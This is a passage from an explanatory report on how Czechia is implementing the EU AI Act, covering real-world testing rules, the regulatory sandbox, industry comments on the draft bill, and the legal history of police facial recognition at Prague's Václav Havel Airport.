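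- the employer can disregard or reverse the software's recommendations
- qualified people oversee the test
- the test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months

Police tests are exempt from the consent rule if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved.

Preuss writes that the Czech authority would have up to 90 days to decide in complex cases, which could put Czech firms at a disadvantage. Under the AI Act, a testing plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days and national law allows tacit approval. The 90-day limit suggests that Czech firms would have to wait for an actual decision. A firm that needs results by a certain date should therefore apply at least three months before the test.

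The supervisor can inspect a test without notice. After a serious incident, or if the firm breaks the conditions, the supervisor can order changes, suspend the test or end it. The provider remains liable for any damage.

In *Regulační sandbox pro AI dle AI Aktu jako opatření na podporu inovací*, a presentation at Masaryk University, Krbušek says the rules are unclear about when an authority must approve a plan. She expects national authorities to take different approaches. She also notes that a firm cannot run one such test across several member states, which limits its value for companies that sell abroad. Her complaint that only the uses in Annex III qualify is out of date, because the Omnibus extended this kind of testing to high-risk products such as medical devices. States may also create a similar framework for certain other products, including vehicles.

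### What the Confederation of Industry wanted to change

In its comments of 23 October 2025, the Confederation accepted the permits but objected to a reporting duty attached to them. Under section 8 of the draft, a permit holder would have 15 days to report any change in the facts on which the permit depends, counted from when the change had happened and the holder knew, or should have known, about it. The Confederation asked for 30 days, and for the law to state whether these are calendar or working days.

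The Confederation argued that a firm may first need a legal analysis or information from several partners and suppliers, and that a hurried report could be incomplete and lead the authority to a wrong decision. It also pointed out that the AI Act sets no time limit for these reports.

The arguments are reasonable, but 15 days is not unusually strict, since the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems the same maximum period to report most serious incidents. The authority also has good reason to want prompt reports, because a permit holder is using or testing a system that has not completed the normal checks. MPO could meet both concerns by requiring a short notice within 15 days and allowing more time for the details.

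The Confederation's other comment was that section 23 of the draft named authorities to deal with the offences in section 21(1) to (4), but none for those in section 21(5) to (8). Under the general Czech act on offences, cases without a named authority normally go to municipal offices. A town hall could therefore have had to decide a case about AI, and a fined company would have had an easy reason to dispute which authority was in charge.

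It is unclear whether MPO adopted either change, as its announcement of the approved bill mentions neither. Before the cabinet vote, Domácí Politika reported unresolved disputes only with ÚOOÚ and NÚKIB, which suggests that MPO had settled the Confederation's comments in some way. The missing authority would have been easy to add, and there was little reason to leave it out, but the outcome on the 15-day limit is harder to predict.

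### The regulatory sandbox

A firm that is unsure how the rules apply to its product could ask to join the sandbox, where it would follow a plan agreed with the authorities. Under the 2025 draft, ÚNMZ would set up the sandbox and ČAS would run it. The roles are probably split this way because the AI Act gives the task of setting up a sandbox to a country's competent authorities. ÚNMZ will be one of these, as the notifying authority, but ČAS will not.

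No firm would have a right to a place in the sandbox. ČAS would publish the conditions and selection criteria, and a firm would have to sign a contract to join. Under the AI Act, applicants must get an answer within three months. They may apply together with a deployer, so the Brno firm could apply with an employer, or a software company with a ministry that wants to use its product.

Small and medium-sized firms have priority access to the sandbox, free of charge apart from exceptional costs. The Omnibus extended the priority to small mid-caps. Krbušek warns that larger companies have no guarantee of free access, and that giving priority to small firms could keep some useful systems out of the sandbox.

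For many firms, the main attraction will be protection from fines. A participant that follows the plan and the conditions, and acts in good faith on the authorities' guidance, cannot be fined for breaching the AI Act. The protection can extend to another law, but only if the authority responsible for that law took part and gave guidance. The Brno firm, for instance, would need ÚOOÚ to be involved to be protected from a data protection fine.

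ČAS would run the sandbox, but ČTÚ would impose most of the fines. The AI Act protects firms that follow the guidance of a competent authority, but if ČAS advised a firm without ČTÚ and ČTÚ later disagreed, the firm might not be able to rely on that advice. ČTÚ should therefore take part in the guidance from the start, or the contract should make clear whose advice counts.

The protection does not cover compensation, so a firm would still have to pay for damage its system caused. The authorities can suspend a test if they find a serious risk that the firm cannot reduce. At the end, the firm receives a report on what it did and learned. Certifiers and supervisors must take the report into account in the firm's favour during the conformity assessment, though it does not replace the assessment.

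Preparations for the sandbox began early but have gone slowly. By May 2025, ČAS had signed a memorandum with the Czech Artificial Intelligence Association on building and running it. The agency's director, Zdeněk Veselý, said then that he had high hopes for AI in industries where Czechia has long experience, such as car manufacturing. In April 2026, ODS urged the government to launch the sandbox as quickly as possible. The sandbox was still in preparation on 1 December 2026, according to MPO (2026).

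If the bill takes as long as the one on the digital economy, Czechia will miss the August 2027 deadline for the sandbox. Krbušek mentions that the AI Act also allows Czechia to join an existing sandbox or set one up with other member states. Either could work temporarily, but a small Czech firm would probably find it harder to get advice in Czech and on Czech law.

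## How has the AI Act affected police facial recognition at Czech airports?

The AI Act has changed how Czech police use facial recognition. In August 2025 they switched off the facial recognition cameras at Prague's Václav Havel Airport, six months after the Act's ban on most live facial recognition by police took effect. The High Court in Prague allowed the system to return at the end of 2025, and it was running again by May 2026. The court's power to authorise the system comes from a separate Czech law, not from the Czech AI bill.

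### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. This means recognising people at a distance as they pass, for example by matching faces on camera to a police database. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with no grace period for older systems. Police may use such a system only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

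- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify a suspect in certain serious crimes, such as murder or drug trafficking, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

The member state must also have a law that allows this use. A court or an independent authority must authorise it in advance, although in urgent cases police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The authorisation must limit the period, the place and the people covered. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, and they may not take action against a person based on a match alone.

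Under these rules, police could ask to use airport cameras to find a murder suspect, but not someone wanted for shoplifting, even if a court had issued an arrest warrant.

*Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* (on the Czech news site danovky.cz) describes police use of facial recognition at airports as generally prohibited, while *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (EPRAVO.CZ, 2026) places these systems in the high-risk category, one level below the bans. Both are partly right. Police use is illegal unless an exception applies, and a system that qualifies for an exception is still high-risk, so it will have to meet further requirements from December 2027.

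### How the Prague system worked

The cameras recorded the face of everyone who passed them at the airport, and software converted the contours of each face into a set of numbers called a bio-index. The system compared these numbers in real time with a database of wanted or missing people, according to EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*. Iuridicum Remedium (IuRe), the Czech member of this European network of digital rights groups, wrote the article.

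The government had planned a larger network. In 2017 it approved more cameras in the airport's transit areas and intended to link Prague with the airports in Brno, Karlovy Vary, Pardubice and Ostrava, according to *Návrh tiskové zprávy*, a draft press release from the Office of the Government (Úřad vlády ČR). *Předkládací zpráva*, a 2019 paper for ministers from the same office, proposed moving 45 cameras from the transit area to public parts of the airport because the distances, angles and light in their original positions were poor. The cameras would then have filmed more people who were not flying, such as relatives waiting for passengers.

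Reported start dates for the system range from 2015 to 2019. IuRe gives 2018, and the 2019 paper still describes a trial, so the later dates may refer to full operation. Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* reported in 2025 that Prague was the only place in Czechia where police had deployed this technology.

Police told the broadcaster that the system had led them to detain 155 people between its launch in 2019 and the end of June 2025, or about two a month. All were subject to arrest warrants, court-ordered detention or prison sentences. It is hard to tell how well the system worked without knowing how often it flagged the wrong person, or how many of the 155 police would have caught at passport control anyway. Some may have been wanted for offences that Article 5 would now exclude.

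### IuRe's complaint and the findings of ÚOOÚ

IuRe began criticising the system in 2021, before the AI Act existed. Václav Mach, a law student who worked with the group, asked the state for details and received only general phrases, according to EDRi's *Big brother at the Prague airport* (2021). In November 2022 the Foreign Police Directorate released some of the information sought in another request and refused the rest. That dispute went to court, and the judgment is published on justice.cz.

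IuRe's lawyers argued that, under data protection law, Czech authorities could process biometric data only if a special law explicitly allowed it. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers personal data in police work, allows biometric identification only when it is strictly necessary and the people affected have adequate safeguards. It normally also requires a legal basis.

The group complained to the data protection office, ÚOOÚ, whose inspection took almost four years. IuRe obtained the result through a freedom of information request in summer 2025. According to EDRi, the inspection confirmed that the system violated data protection law, but the office had taken no effective action while the inspection was under way.

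### Why police switched the cameras off

Police said the switch-off in August 2025 happened because Czech law had changed in line with the AI Act and they now needed permission from a presiding judge in Prague, Radio Prague International reported. They did not attribute it to ÚOOÚ's findings.

IuRe also credits the AI Act, but says police should have stopped in February, when the ban took effect. The Act's text supports this, because between February and August Czechia had neither a law allowing the system nor a court's permission to use it, and the Act did not exempt older systems from the ban. The police explanation for stopping in August does not explain why they kept using the system after February.

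Nobody could have fined the police under the AI Act for those six months, because its penalty provisions started to apply only on 2 August 2025.

IuRe originally based its case against the system on data protection law. The AI Act then added a clear ban with a starting date, but police did not switch the cameras off until Czech law also required a judge's permission.

### The Interior Ministry's proposal and the new law

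The Interior Ministry had been trying to legalise the cameras since 2024. *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic* (Trojánek, 2024), an article by a member of IuRe, reports that the government adopted the ministry's proposal for automated facial recognition at international airports in September 2024. Ministers cut how long police could keep data on unrecognised visitors from 90 to 30 days. The ministry had not originally meant to limit the rules to airports, and did so only after comments from civil society.

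IuRe's main objection was about who decides whose face goes into the database. The group reads the AI Act as requiring a court or another independent authority to approve the search for each person, but the ministry's proposal also let a court approve "predefined categories of persons". A judge might approve a category such as suspected drug traffickers, and police would then choose who belonged to it. IuRe said such a vague definition could put virtually anyone under surveillance.

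Trojánek reports no reply from the ministry. A practical defence of using broad categories could be that a police database changes daily and a judge could not examine every new name. The AI Act also requires the court to limit the "personal scope" of a permission, which could be read as allowing well-defined groups. "Virtually anyone" is probably an exaggeration, since police must still pursue one of the three purposes in Article 5. But the broader the categories, the less a judge knows about the people police are looking for, and Article 5 permits searches only for specific individuals.

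A year later, the legal scholars Shpakovych and Škurek (2025) made a similar criticism in *The Legal Regulation of the Facial Recognition and Real-Time Remote Biometric Identification*. They concluded that the Czech rules would exempt "relatively vaguely defined groups of persons" from a court's control over the database. In their view, this would in some cases remove the Act's most basic safeguard against abuse.

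The proposal passed parliament in June 2025, when the Senate approved an amendment to the Police Act that included rules for biometric identification at international airports, with a court's permission and supervision by ÚOOÚ (Chochola, 2025, *Právo na víkend*). The amendment appears to have been published as *Akt č. 230/2025 Sb* (Sbírka zákonů, 2025). The Personal Data Processing Act (Act No. 110/2019 Coll.) contains the procedure for the court's permission.

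Czechia therefore already has a national legal basis for the airport cameras, and police do not have to wait for the AI bill. The bill would only add supervision by ÚOOÚ under the AI Act.

It is unclear what happened to the shorter retention period. Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) says the system stores data for 90 days, the period ministers had agreed to shorten. Parliament may have restored the longer limit, or the article may describe the old system or a different kind of data.

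### What the High Court allowed

The application reached the High Court in Prague in December 2025. danovky.cz and EPRAVO.CZ identify the applicant only as the administrator of the airport's security system. The administrator is probably a state body rather than the company that runs the airport, because the data is processed at the Interior Ministry and police manage the database. Neither article names the airport, but Pitterlingová's *Authorization of Biometric Identification CCTV Systems at Prague Airport* and Expats.cz both identify it as Václav Havel Airport.

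The application divided the airport into two zones. The first begins after the security check or, for flights outside the Schengen area, after border control. The administrator wanted to use fixed cameras and the cameras in the automatic passport gates there. The second zone is open to everyone and includes the arrival and departure halls, where the system would identify people only in selected places.

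The AI Act treats a place as publicly accessible even if people need a ticket to enter, so Article 5 can apply in a departure lounge. However, the Act's preamble excludes border control areas, so the administrator may not have needed permission under Article 5 for the cameras in the passport gates.

The court accepted that the system seriously interferes with privacy. It can make people feel constantly watched, and its mistakes can have discriminatory effects. The court then considered whether the system was necessary and whether its benefits justified the harm.

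On necessity, the judges concluded that ordinary camera recordings, border checks and more security staff could not identify people as quickly and accurately as facial recognition. The system can also recognise a suspect who travels on altered documents. This argument is strongest for flights within the Schengen area, where passengers normally do not go through passport control. The court added that more physical checks and random searches would intrude on travellers much more than the cameras.

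On proportionality, the court gave weight to the large crowds at an international airport and the public interest in finding dangerous people early. It also relied on these safeguards:

- The system has no internet connection and uses encrypted communication.
- Few people can access the results, and trained staff assess every match.
- Police treat a match as a lead that they must verify.
- The cameras cover busy points, such as the areas around information boards, but not places for resting or shopping.
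- The permission is temporary, and a new application would require a review of the system's effects and results.

The permit's exact duration is secret for security and intelligence reasons, as are the number and positions of the cameras. Expats.cz reports that a permit may last up to 12 months. If the period started with the ruling, the permit will expire by around the end of 2026. It could expire later if the court counted from the day the cameras restarted.

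danovky.cz calls the ruling the first practical application of Article 5. Preuss (2026), in *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, likewise presents it as a first decision on biometric identification under the AI Act. It may well be the first time a Czech court authorised such a system under the article, but Article 5 had already had a practical effect when police switched the cameras off.

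### Criticism of the ruling

The court stressed that the system looks for specific people rather than recognising everyone, but the cameras must still process the face of every passer-by to find them. Jan Vobořil of IuRe warned that someone could misuse the database of bio-indexes if its security failed, Expats.cz reported. The court considered a leak unlikely because the system is closed. Isolation protects the data well against outside hackers, but less well against misuse by people with access.

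The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the ruling. There are good reasons not to publish a map of the cameras, but it is harder to see how knowing the length of the permit would help a suspect avoid them. If the court grants a new permit, publishing figures on correct and false matches would help the public judge whether the system is worth the intrusion, without revealing where the cameras are.

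In late February 2026, police were still preparing to restart the system and promised to announce the timing in advance. It was back in operation by 28 May, according to EDRi's *A push back to Czech football club‘s plan to install facial recognition* (2026). IuRe, which also wrote this article, called the restart unfortunate but acknowledged that it came after the necessary legislation and a court's approval.

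### Pressure to use facial recognition elsewhere

Vobořil also thought it very likely that the airport rules could later extend to other public places. A dispute over football stadiums soon lent some support to his prediction. On 9 May 2026, hundreds of Slavia Prague fans stormed the pitch during a match against Sparta. Slavia's president, Jaroslav Tvrdík, said the club already had facial recognition cameras worth CZK 16 million (about EUR 660,000) and that its owner wanted to turn them on and pay any fines.

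Tvrdík dropped the plan about a week later, after a meeting at ÚOOÚ, and said the AI Act was the main obstacle. But Article 5's ban on live identification covers only law enforcement by the police or on their behalf. Data protection law would probably have been the bigger problem for a club acting on its own.

The government is preparing a law for stadiums, with a register of banned fans and biometric checks at the entrance. iROZHLAS (2026) reported that the sports minister, Šťastný, said the checks would be anonymous and the system would immediately delete the record of anyone not in the database. Immediate deletion would be much stricter than keeping airport data for 30 or 90 days, but the system would still have to scan every fan. Article 5 might not apply if fans had to stop and face a camera at the gate, because the Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their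 active involvement.

Police also have a Digital Personal Image system, which compares photographs of unknown people with about 20 million photographs from identity cards and passports. Article 5's ban on real-time identification does not cover the system because it searches existing photographs rather than live video. Police say they use it, for example, to identify the dead, while IuRe warns that it could also identify people at demonstrations. ÚOOÚ concluded that the system lacked a sufficient legal basis, according to EDRi.

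Private companies are also experimenting with face analysis. *Kamer analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá* (Trojánek, 2026) describes cameras in Traficon tobacco shops that estimate customers' age and sex to choose advertisements. Trojánek also criticises the Beats for Love music festival in Ostrava, which photographed visitors' faces at the entrance and linked the pictures to their wristbands to prevent ticket fraud.

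In these articles, IuRe criticises the airport rules, police databases and private cameras rather than the AI bill. It wants parliament to set clear limits on how police may process biometric data, and has called on the interior minister to start a review of the law. The AI bill would not meet that demand, since it leaves the rules on police databases to other laws.
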